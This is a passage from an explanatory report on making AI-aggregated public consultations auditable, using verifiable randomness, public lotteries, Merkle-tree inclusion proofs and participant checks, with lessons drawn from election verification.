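Fixed survey questions are easier to audit because nobody has to interpret the answers. Anthropic has also surveyed Americans about AI and reports "broad consensus across topics", with people differing mostly in how strongly they held a view. To check this, an outsider needs the answers broken down by group and a definition of consensus that Anthropic set before it saw any answers.

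### What each process published

| | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's collective alignment | The 81,000 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input released | Yes, anonymised statements and votes | Yes, a dataset of public input | Selected quotations |
| Exclusions logged | Partly: data from before cleaning, moderation criteria and examples | Partly: an account of proposals not adopted | None evident |
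| Code released | Yes | None announced | None evident |
| Final drafting traceable | Mostly, though the reasons for some choices are missing | No, because the review was internal | No, because the labels behind the themes are not public |
| Participants ratified the result | No | No | No |

The 2023 experiment, though the oldest of the three, is still the easiest to audit. It had far less text than the interviews, and its participants voted on statements, which are easier to publish anonymously than accounts of people's lives. It is therefore a better model for drafting rules than for summarising interviews. None of the three asked participants to approve the final text, a check that the Habermas Machine includes.

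Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* describes a project in which groups without special expertise wrote guidelines for AI systems, using software that anyone can inspect and reuse. One group's input led to a guideline about prioritising legal counsel over parole officers, a need that the organisation thinks outside experts would probably have missed. As with Consult, checking that result would require the group's statements and votes as well as the code.

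### Recording the positions that lost

All three processes published more about the winning views than the losing ones. Beltoft and colleagues argue that nobody can audit a constitution for capture by one faction if it records only the winning positions. Outsiders can see that the same group loses at every revision only if someone wrote down what that group wanted.

They propose giving every provision one of three labels:

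- **Settled:** deliberation has ended without serious objection.
- **Contested:** informed people in good faith still disagree, and the disagreement follows social groups. The document prints the minority's version beside the main one.
- **Underdetermined:** the document deliberately leaves the question open, for example because the law differs between countries.

Anyone who wants a provision labelled as contested has to show that the disagreement is about values rather than facts and is shared by a group rather than a few individuals. This keeps people from using the label to avoid hard decisions. The same body drafts both versions, because a minority text written by someone else might lose because it was written less well.

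The proposal would have changed the 2023 constitution. The scoring method dropped statements that divided the two opinion groups, so a reader of the 75 principles can't tell where the groups disagreed. An outsider could use the published votes to list the statements that the smaller group supported and the larger group blocked. Those statements might not qualify as contested under the proposal, because participants only voted on them and never discussed them.

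Beltoft and colleagues also simulated their process. It remained stable when half of the citizens were malicious, provided that three-quarters of the committee members who deliberate on the text acted in good faith. This helps address the worry that open participation lets trolls write the rules. The result offers much less reassurance about a biased committee, because it assumes that most members are honest.

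## Publicly verifiable randomness for the stochastic steps

An aggregator makes random choices at several points. Whoever controls one of those choices can steer the result without touching a submission.

| Where chance enters | What an operator could gain by picking the draw | Can outsiders repeat it from a published seed? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing participants | A panel that leans his way | Yes, with the list of volunteers |
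| Order in which people see statements | More votes from people likely to agree | Yes, with a log of arrivals and votes |
| Division into batches | A summary that loses a thinly spread concern | Yes |
| Starting points for opinion groups | Group boundaries that help a favoured statement | Yes |
| Token sampling | Softer wording, or an omission | Only if the model's computation is repeatable |
| Tie-breaking | The winner of the tie | Yes |
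| Audit sample | A sample that misses the errors | Yes |

Suppose 5% of an aggregator's runs leave out a concern that embarrasses the operator. The chance that 20 runs all include it is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. An operator who can run the model 20 times in private and publish one result therefore has a 64% chance of getting a run that omits the concern. With 59 runs, his chance is 95%.

He gains even if he has no particular omission in mind. If he publishes whichever of the 20 summaries describes the policy most warmly, it will on average be warmer than about 95% of the summaries the aggregator could have produced.

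The same arithmetic applies to the audit. If officials can draw 20 samples in private and keep the most convenient one, a 5% risk limit becomes a risk of up to 64%. Officials who already know where the errors are could choose without reading the samples.

### Commit first, then draw

The remedy is for the organiser to fix everything else before anyone knows the random numbers. Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues (2019), in *A Reference for Randomness Beacons*, set out a procedure for this, using the choice of polling places to audit as their example. For a consultation, it would run as follows:

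1. The organiser closes the file of submissions, numbers them, and writes a program that carries out the whole pipeline from a single seed.
2. He writes a statement that gives the model version, the prompts, the number of runs and a hash of every file. It also names the public source of the seed, the exact time at which he will take it, and what he will do if the source fails.
3. He publishes one hash of the program and the statement together.
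4. At the stated time, the source publishes a random value. The seed is the hash of the organiser's published hash joined to that value.
5. The program derives every random choice from the seed.
6. The organiser publishes the program, the statement, the seed and all the outputs, so that anyone with the submissions can repeat the steps.

Step 5 needs a public function that turns one seed into many random numbers. The program can hash the seed together with a counter (1, 2, 3 and so on) to get a new, very large number each time. To pick one of 25 items, it divides that number by 25 and adds one to the remainder, giving a position from 1 to 25.

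A worked example from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, shows why the order of these steps matters. Eastlake (2004), in *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*, lists 25 imaginary volunteers and derives a first random number. Dividing that number by 25 leaves a remainder of 16, which picks volunteer 17, Lee. If somebody deletes the last name from the list, the program divides the same number by 24, the remainder is 17, and the first pick is volunteer 18, Longsuffering. Later picks may change too.

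Once the seed is public, any small edit works like a fresh draw. An official could remove a duplicate submission or add a space to a prompt, check the result, and try again until he was back to his 64%. Eastlake's rule is to leave doubtful entries on the numbered list and skip them if they are drawn. In a consultation, suspected bots would keep their numbers on the manifest, and the program would skip them if they were drawn.

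The IETF had to apply this rule to its own timetable in 2025. People could contest the list of volunteers until 7 July, so after feedback on the timing, the committee's chair moved every seed source to a later date, according to the IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Volunteer Selection Process* (2025). Otherwise, people might have challenged a name after learning part of the seed.

Kelsey and colleagues also recommend that users who don't publish their statement beforehand take the value issued at noon, so that nobody can search through many times of day for a convenient one. This is a weak substitute for publishing first. The statement's hash is part of the seed, so someone who hasn't yet published the hash can reword a sentence of the statement and get a different seed.

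An aggregator also needs two seeds, one for the batches and one for the audit sample. If one seed set both, the operator would know, while still editing the synthesis, which submissions the auditors would read. The organiser should take the second seed only after publishing the synthesis and the labels.

### Sources of random numbers

**Public dice** need no technology. Appel and Stark call Colorado's ceremony, which is on video, a good model. Twenty rolls of a ten-sided die give 10²⁰ possible seeds, far too many for anyone to prepare for. Outsiders have to trust that the dice were fair and that the recording is genuine. If opposing groups each bring and roll their own dice, no single group can control the whole seed.

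**The NIST beacon** is a public service that publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds. Each value has a number, a time, a signature and the hash of the value before it, so NIST could not quietly change an old one. The cryptographer Ron Rivest encouraged NIST to build the beacon because he thought it could help with audits of voting machines, according to NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*.

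But these features can't prove that nobody at NIST knew a value early. Kelsey and colleagues discuss attacks by a malicious insider, including predicting and biasing values. Their partial answer is to mix in unpredictable outside data from time to time, which stops an operator from computing values far ahead. The service is still labeled "beta", and the reference document was a draft as of January 2025.

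Users can reduce their dependence on one operator by combining beacons. Under the procedure from Kelsey and colleagues, each beacon publishes the hash of a secret value and reveals the value a minute later. This prevents a dishonest beacon from waiting for the other's value and then choosing its own to suit, as it could if the two values were simply joined. A beacon that reveals a different value fails the check against its hash, so one honest beacon is enough to make the result unpredictable. A dishonest beacon can still withhold its value and spoil the attempt, which is one reason to state in advance what happens after a failure.

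**drand** spreads trust over many organisations. Cloudflare's *League of Entropy* lists Cloudflare, the Swiss university EPFL and the Ethereum Foundation among its members. Each member holds one share of a signing key that nobody holds in full. In every round, members use their shares to sign the same message, and any large enough group of these partial signatures combines into one complete signature, which supplies the random value. According to Cloudflare, the signature is the same whichever members contribute, and a smaller group can neither predict nor influence it.

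drand's *Security Model* requires the cooperation of more than half of the members. drand's *quicknet is live* (2023) gives the network's size as 23 nodes, so at least 12 would have to collude. They could then compute every future value, although they couldn't change any. For an aggregator, foreknowledge is enough to cheat, because an operator who knows the seed can try 20 prompts in private and commit to the one with the best result. Issuing new shares wouldn't shut out a group that had already collected enough of the old ones, since the sequence of values stays the same. The network would have to start again with a new key.

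**Quantum beacons** use measurements that, according to physics, nobody can predict. CURBy, a University of Colorado service that opened in 2025, uses pairs of entangled photons, particles of light whose measured properties are linked. The Quantum Insider's *NIST-led Team Uses Quantum Mechanics to Make a Factory For Random Numbers* describes how equipment sends the two photons of each pair to separate labs and measures them, 250,000 times a second. A program then turns the results into 512 random bits. The design relies on a Bell test, which checks whether the paired results match in a way that no prearranged plan could produce.

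IEEE Spectrum reports that NIST runs the test, the university processes the data, and drand supplies an independent number for the processing. Each publishes a chain of hashes linked to the others' chains, so none of them could rewrite its records alone without being noticed. According to Quantum Computing Report, 99.7% of attempts in the first 40 days succeeded.

The Bell test gives the people running the experiment good reason to trust their random numbers, which NIST calls internal assurance. Outsiders still have to trust that the published data came from the experiment. The extra physical certainty adds little to a consultation, because an operator is far more likely to cheat by choosing among runs than by predicting a well-run beacon.

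The IETF uses **government lotteries** to randomly select ten volunteers each year for the committee that nominates its leaders. Eastlake recommends lotteries because they happen on time, and because anyone who rigged one would do it for the prize money, not to influence the committee. Stock prices have caused problems when trading stopped or a newspaper rounded the figures differently. He suggests using three or four sources and putting one that is hard to manipulate last. By then everyone knows the earlier numbers, so if the last source were a football score, someone able to influence the match could work out which committee each score would produce.

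In July 2026, the IETF used the results of four lotteries, from New Zealand, the US, Europe and Western Australia, to pick members of its nominating committee from 168 volunteers. For each pick, the committee's chair published the hash value, the size of the remaining pool and the name (Mishra, 2026, *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 9/10 Volunteers*). People then had a period in which to object, and Mishra's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers* reports no challenges. This is mild evidence that the procedure satisfies a technically expert community, most of whom could rerun the calculation themselves.

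A lottery result joined to a drand value would suit most consultations. To know the seed early, someone would have to corrupt both.

### Choosing people by public lottery

The IETF's selection has few conditions, such as a limit of two members from the same employer. Selecting a citizens' assembly is harder, because its members have to match the population in age, gender, region and often education, and volunteers usually do not. Organisers therefore use software to find panels that fill the quotas while giving volunteers chances of selection that are as equal as possible. The software then picks one of these panels at random, so observers cannot watch the draw.

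*Fair Sortition Made Transparent* (Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia, 2021) proposes making the random step public. The software produces a fixed list of panels that all meet the quotas, and the organiser draws one with equal probability. If the list has 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, he can draw three numbered balls in front of a camera. A volunteer can count the panels she appears on, and if there are 40, her chance of selection is 4%.

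Using a list of panels makes the volunteers' chances less precise. If the fairest chance for a volunteer is 4.37%, a list of 1,000 panels can give her 4.3% or 4.4% but nothing between. Rounding everyone's chances at once is difficult because every panel still has to meet the quotas. The researchers proved limits on how much fairness the list can lose compared with the best software, and their experiments on data from real assemblies suggest that the method is practical. The organiser still has to publish the list before the draw, and he can use code numbers to keep the volunteers' names private.

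People who are selected often decline. If the organiser publishes a ranked list of substitutes, someone who declines knows who will take her place and can in effect hand over her seat. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2024), a draft revision of the IETF procedure, describes an optional fix in which the administrator commits beforehand to secret values and reveals one after each round of refusals to reshuffle the remaining people.

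### What a public seed cannot fix

A public seed controls token sampling only if the model's computation is repeatable and someone else can run it. Kelsey and colleagues require a program that is entirely deterministic once it has the seed, and ordinary language-model servers don't meet that condition. On such a server, the operator can submit the same prompt with the same public seed 20 times, get several different texts and publish the one they prefer.

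An organiser who copied the assembly method here could rig the list before the draw. He would be meant to run the aggregator 20 times, publish a hash of each summary, and let a public draw decide which becomes official. But he could run it 400 times first. If 5% of runs omit the awkward concern, about 20 of the 400 would omit it, and he could list only those. A list of panels is less vulnerable because anyone can check the quotas and count how often each volunteer appears. To make a list of summaries trustworthy, someone independent would have to watch the runs or confirm their number from the supplier's logs.

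An organiser could play a similar trick with hash commitments by publishing 20 hashes in 20 obscure places, each for a different prompt, and later pointing only to the one that turned out well. Publishing a single hash on the consultation's own page before the seed's stated time prevents this.

Randomizing the order of statements requires a different method because people vote over days or weeks. If the platform used one public seed throughout, a campaigner who knew the software could calculate when to join in order to see a particular statement. The platform could instead use the first beacon value issued after each person arrives. It would still control the record of arrival times, so participants would need some proof of when they joined.

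An honest draw can still leave out a concern by chance. A concern that is missing from 5% of runs will be missing from about one official summary in 20, and a public seed shows only that nobody arranged the omission. The organiser should therefore publish several runs, as recommended earlier, and derive all their seeds from the same public value. If a concern appears in 13 of 20 runs, readers can see that a different draw could easily have changed whether the official summary included it. Twenty runs give only a rough estimate, however, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 85%.

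The organiser can also promise that the synthesis will include every theme that appears in at least half of the runs. A theme with an 80% chance of appearing in each run would be missing from a single summary one time in five, but with 20 runs this rule would omit it less than one time in 1,000. A theme with about a 50% chance of appearing in each run would still have only about an even chance of being included.

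## How participants could verify that their input counted

Anyone can check that a public seed set an aggregator's random steps, but a participant can't learn from the seed whether the organiser kept her submission. Designers of online voting face the same problem, because online voters see only a message on a screen instead of watching their papers drop into the box at a polling station.

### Three checks on a vote

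A voting system is end-to-end verifiable if people can check every step from a voter's choice to the result. Kulyk, Henzel and colleagues, in *Comparing “Challenge-Based” and “Code-Based” Internet Voting Verification Implementations*, describe three checks:

- **Cast as intended:** the vote that left the voter's device is the one she chose.
- **Recorded as cast:** the vote in the ballot box is the one that left her device.
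- **Tallied as recorded:** the result is the correct count of the votes in the box.

*Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026) uses "individual verifiability" for a voter's ability to check that her ballot was collected, and "universal verifiability" for anyone's ability to check the outcome. Only the voter can do the first check, because nobody else knows what she chose. An election needs both checks, because a correct count of the collected votes can still omit a vote that was lost before collection.

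Estonia has allowed online voting since 2005. In *Verifiable Internet Voting in Estonia*, Heiberg and Willemson describe a phone check, introduced in 2013, that covers the first two steps. Auditors check the count separately. On the blog Gafgaf (2023), an Estonian critic objects that the two kinds of check are not linked.

A dispute over 8,000 online votes in Estonia's 2025 local elections shows why the link between a recorded vote and the count matters. Officials annulled these votes before counting, at a stage the phone check doesn't cover. In ERR News' *Electoral office*, the head of that office says nobody could add, delete or alter votes undetected at any stage, because officials process them on an offline computer that an auditor checks. He may be right, but a voter can't confirm it with her phone. *I-voting*, a page by Estonia's information system authority (RIA), rates the risk of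 votes being deleted from the electronic ballot box as low, but lists making the system easier to audit as work still to do.

Filters in a consultation work at the same stage, after a submission has arrived and before anyone counts it.

| Check | What it means for a written submission | What the participant can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Cast as intended | The text is what she meant to send | Easy for typed text; for a recorded conversation, she has to read the transcript |
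| Recorded as cast | The same text is in the organiser's file | Provable with a hash and a receipt |
| Tallied as recorded | The aggregator used the text properly | Provable for theme counts, if the organiser publishes the labels; not for a summary written directly from the text |

### Proving that a submission is in the file

The organiser could publish a list of all the hashes and let each participant look for hers. A Merkle tree does the same job with a single published hash. With eight submissions, it works as follows:

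1. The software hashes each submission, giving H1 to H8.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, giving H12, H34, H56 and H78.
3. It does the same again, giving H1234 and H5678.
4. It hashes those two together. The result is the root, which the organiser publishes.

The person who sent submission 5 receives three hashes, H6, H78 and H1234, as her inclusion proof. She hashes her own text to get H5, combines it with H6 to get H56, combines that with H78 to get H5678, and combines H1234 with that to get the root. If her result equals the published root, her exact text is in the file. If the organiser had changed one letter of her text, her result would not match the published root.

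The proof grows slowly with the size of the consultation. It takes 14 hashes for 10,000 submissions and 17 for the 118,756 responses to the vaping consultation.

Everyone has to see the same root. Otherwise, the organiser could build one tree that includes the critical letters and another that leaves them out, then send critics proofs from the first and analyse the second. Printing the root in a newspaper would prevent this, provided that an auditor also checks that the aggregator's input file produces the printed root.

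Each participant also needs a separate entry. If 500 people send the same campaign letter, all 500 texts have the same hash, so the organiser could keep one copy and send everyone the same valid proof. For this reason, *Secrecy and Verifiability* argues that voters must be able to uniquely identify their ballots. The random numbers that stop outsiders from guessing short submissions also solve this problem if each participant's browser adds its own.

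A participant whose entry is missing has to prove that she sent it. Voters who use touchscreen machines can't prove what they selected. Appel and Stark calculate that if a hacked machine alters 5% of votes and 7% of voters check carefully, one voter in 285 will complain, and few officials would cancel an election over that. A consultation website can avoid the problem by giving each participant a digitally signed receipt with the hash of her text. If no entry matches the receipt, she has evidence that anyone can examine.

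Participants should check on a second device, since malicious software on the first could display a false result. *MultiBallot* (2026), a protocol for collecting signatures online in Switzerland, guarantees that a successful check means the person's participation is on the public list, unless an attacker controls both devices.

An inclusion proof also doesn't show what happened to a submission after it was recorded. Officials could record a submission, issue a valid proof and then remove the text as a duplicate. *Cryptographic Verifiability for Voter Registration Systems* (2025) proposes letting voters see whether and when anyone changed their registration. A consultation could likewise show participants every logged change to their entries, including removal.

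### How many people need to check

If an official drops 300 submissions and each person who sent one independently has a 1% chance of checking, the chance that none of them checks is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Somebody therefore notices the loss with about 95% probability, regardless of the total number of submissions.

| Submissions dropped | 0.1% check | 1% check | 4% check | 10% check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
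| 30 | 3% | 26% | 71% | 96% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 3,000 | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

*Publicly auditable privacy-preserving electoral rolls* (2024) gives a similar estimate for an election with about a million voters. If 2,500 random voters have their receipts and roll entries checked, the chance of missing fraud over who was eligible to vote is below 0.0005. By the simple formula used here, the chance is that low only if there are at least roughly 3,000 false entries. The same checks would have a 1 in 400 chance of finding a single false entry.

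These calculations assume that the official can't predict who will check. But he could guess that a trade association with a lawyer probably will and that someone who typed one line on a bus probably won't. If he drops only people with a 0.1% chance of checking, the chance that anyone notices the loss of 300 submissions falls from 95% to 26%. An auditor could counter this by asking a random sample of participants to check. She would have to draw the sample from a list that the official can't edit, such as confirmation emails held by another company, because the people he dropped would be missing from his file.

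The organiser also has to act on complaints. If 300 submissions were dropped and 1% of the people affected checked, about three would complain. The organiser could apologise for a technical fault, restore those three submissions and leave out the other 297. The rules should therefore require a full comparison of the file with the server logs if even one signed receipt has neither a matching entry nor a logged removal.

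In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues calculate how few complaints a fraud could produce in an election with a 1% margin and 1,000 voters per polling place. If voters correct 20% of the altered ballots, a fraud just large enough to change the winner produces an average of 1.25 complaints per polling place. If they correct 80%, it produces an average of 20.

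### How many people do check

Bernhard and colleagues also ran the experiment with altered ballots mentioned earlier, in which 241 people voted at mock polling places in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Without prompting, only 40% of participants looked at the printout, and 6.6% told a poll worker about the error. Spoken reminders after voting raised reporting to 14% on average. When participants also had a written list of candidates to vote for, 73% of those who kept to the list reported the error.

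*Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore, 2020) reports that voters mostly can check their printed ballots but mostly don't. In a later experiment, reported in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum, 2022), participants were required to compare their printouts with the list they had voted from, and they made four errors in 1,440 contests.

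People often miss errors in a record when they check it from memory. Appel's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* describes a study that showed people a blank copy of their ballot just after they had voted. Most didn't notice that some contests were wrong or missing. An organiser should therefore show participants their own saved copy beside the stored version, not just ask whether the stored version looks right.

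Online voters in Estonia check their votes somewhat more often than they used to. Heiberg and Willemson report that 3.43% of online votes were checked in the 2013 local elections and 4.04% in the 2014 European election. RIA reports nearly 10% in the 2024 European election, the highest rate so far. In a 2025 public test of phone voting, 204 of 2,430 people (8.4%) checked their votes, according to ERR News' *Estonians worldwide test new mobile online voting app*, but people who volunteer to test an app are probably more curious than most voters.

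*An Internet Voting System Fatally Flawed in Creative New Ways* (2024) argues that if only 7% of voters properly check a printout they are holding, fewer will look up a digital signature on a public website days later. The Estonian rates don't contradict this, because Estonians check immediately after voting, and running a check is easier than noticing an error and reporting it. A consultation might email participants an invitation to check weeks after they wrote in, so the 1% in the calculation is a cautious guess. If it is about right, checks by participants can expose the loss of hundreds of submissions but will usually miss the loss of thirty.

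### Seeing how the aggregator read a submission

An aggregator can keep a submission and still misclassify it. When a model assigns themes to submissions, the organiser can give each participant a page that shows her text, its themes, the passage that supports each theme and any change an official made. She can then object to any theme assigned to her text.

The dashboard for the EU's Digital Fairness Act consultation already lets participants check much of how a model handled their input. One view shows any submission in full beside the topics and quotations that the model extracted from it, and users can switch between runs of the model. But Bertaglia and colleagues built the dashboard mainly for policy analysis and don't describe a way for respondents to correct a topic. The menu lists submissions by document number, organisation, country, language and date, so a private individual would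 need her document number to find her submission easily.

Some products let participants correct the AI's interpretation of what they said. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, a Dutch tool for group meetings. Participants scan a QR code and record their small-group conversations on their own phones. The software transcribes the recordings and identifies themes while participants are still in the room and can challenge and refine its interpretation. The company behind Dembrane claims almost 3,000 projects in two years. The article doesn't report how often participants correct the software or how much their corrections change the analysis, so it is evidence that the approach is feasible, but not that it works well. A confident speaker might also push through a correction that quieter people would dispute.

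A large written consultation needs rules for how participants contest the labels on their responses. A participant who sees the model's label first, such as "cost", may accept it too easily, as reviewers of government tools may have done. The organiser could ask her to pick her own themes from the list before showing her the model's choices. Someone also has to judge each objection against the text she originally sent. Otherwise, a campaign could inflate the totals by asking its supporters to claim three extra themes each.

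A small number of checkers is more useful for finding mislabelled submissions than for finding missing ones. If 100 people check their labels and the model has mislabelled one submission in ten, about ten of them should have grounds to object. Checkers are volunteers, so the organiser shouldn't assume that the error rate among their submissions applies to everyone's.

If the organiser publishes the labels under the entry numbers used in the Merkle tree, anyone can add them up and compare the totals with the report. A participant who has checked her own entry then knows that her labels are in those totals. This comes close to end-to-end verifiability and supplies the link that the Estonian critic found missing, but it doesn't help her if the theme list left out her actual point.

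### Why the final text can't prove that one person counted

A participant would struggle to check whether her submission changed the synthesis, because one submission among thousands rarely changes what a summary says, and the text differs between runs anyway. Suppose a concern appears in 50% of summaries without her submission and in 50.5% with it. An 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would require about 124,000 runs with her submission and another 124,000 without it.

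Even with a fixed random seed, a change in the output after a submission is removed doesn't show that the submission's content mattered. If the software divides submissions into batches of 100 in order of arrival, removing the first one moves a submission across every batch boundary, so every batch summary may change. Removing a blank form from the same position would have the same effect.

There is also a precise limit on what a text can reveal about one person if the organiser has promised privacy. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by only a limited factor. For any set of possible texts S, the guarantee is

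P(text in S, with her submission) ≤ e^ε × P(text in S, without it),

and the same must hold with the two cases swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and smaller values give more privacy.

A reader may try to decide from the synthesis whether it used a participant's submission. If he wrongly answers yes 5% of the time when the submission was left out, then under ε-differential privacy he can correctly answer yes at most e^ε times as often when it was included. At ε = 1, the limit is 2.718 × 5%, or 13.6%, so he will miss the submission at least 86.4% of the time, whatever test he uses. At ε = 0.1, the limit is 5.5%, barely better than guessing. At ε = 3, the same rule applied to his "no" answers gives a limit of about 95%, which constrains him very little.

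If an organiser guarantees that nobody can tell from the report who took part, a participant can't tell from it whether her own submission was included. Ordinary language-model summaries don't come with this guarantee. A summary that quotes an unusual sentence word for word shows that the aggregator used the submission containing it.

The limit weakens quickly as a group grows. For *k* people, the factor is e^(kε), so at ε = 1 the guarantee hardly restricts the combined effect of even three people. It is reasonable to ask whether 500 people with the same concern influenced a summary, and an auditor can find out by adding or removing their submissions in a test file, as described earlier.

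Neither an election nor an AI aggregator promises each participant influence over the result. One ballot almost never decides the winner, but a voter can reasonably be satisfied if her ballot is in the count. Similarly, proof that a submission counted has to come from the record the organiser kept while the aggregator ran.

A website could show a participant the summary sentence that her comment supposedly influenced. Such a link isn't proof, because software can create it after the summary is finished by finding the sentence closest in meaning to her comment. Almost any comment has a closest sentence, even if the model never read that comment. An auditor can test the links by randomly holding back 100 submissions from a trial run and then running the linking software on them too. If it links 75 of 100 processed submissions and 70 of 100 held-back ones, its links are very weak evidence of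 what the model used.

Links between submissions and summary points are more credible if the aggregator records them as it goes. Each batch summary could list the ID numbers of the submissions behind each point, and the organiser could publish a hash of those lists before the merging step. The model could still list the wrong numbers, because it generates them the same way as the rest of its text. A reader can check whether a listed submission makes the point, but even if it does, the summary might have included the point without it.

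### Receipts, vote buying and coercion

In an election, a voter with a receipt proving how she voted could sell her vote, or an employer or relative could demand to see the receipt. To prevent this, Estonia lets people vote online more than once and counts only the last vote, with any paper ballot taking priority, according to NDI's *Internet Voting in Estonia* (2013). A buyer who watches someone vote can't be sure that she won't change her vote later. Estonia also lets voters check their online votes only within 15 minutes of voting and at most three times, according to Европейская правда's *На парламентских выборах в Эстонии можно будет проголосовать и со смартфона* (2026).

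Secrecy usually matters less in consultations than in elections. Organisers often publish responses with names attached, and anyone can show an employer a copy of their letter. Paying people to write letters also achieves less if officials weigh the arguments instead of counting supporters.

However, a signed receipt proves that she sent the letter, while a copy proves only that she wrote it. A company that paid people to take part could use receipts to check that they had. Suppose 480 people support a merger and 520 oppose it. At £5 per receipt, the company could buy 41 more letters of support for £205, and the report would show a majority in favour. Employers could also ask staff for receipts. The risk is greater when people vote on one another's statements, because the votes count directly towards the scores. It is also greater when the subject is their own employer, landlord or care home.

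Hiding the content of submissions doesn't fully protect participants from coercion. A receipt that contains only a hash of the text combined with a random number reveals nothing by itself, but an employer can demand the text and the number too. The organiser could let people replace their submissions until the closing date, as Estonia does with online votes. To protect participants, the organiser would have to hide which submissions they had replaced, and then outsiders couldn't tell a replaced submission from one that an official had deleted.

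The signed receipt seems the better choice for a consultation on a road or a tax, because lost or wrongly filtered submissions are probably a bigger risk there than coercion. A brief private check like Estonia's would be safer for a vote among a company's staff on their working conditions, even though an employee who found her vote missing would have a harder time proving it.
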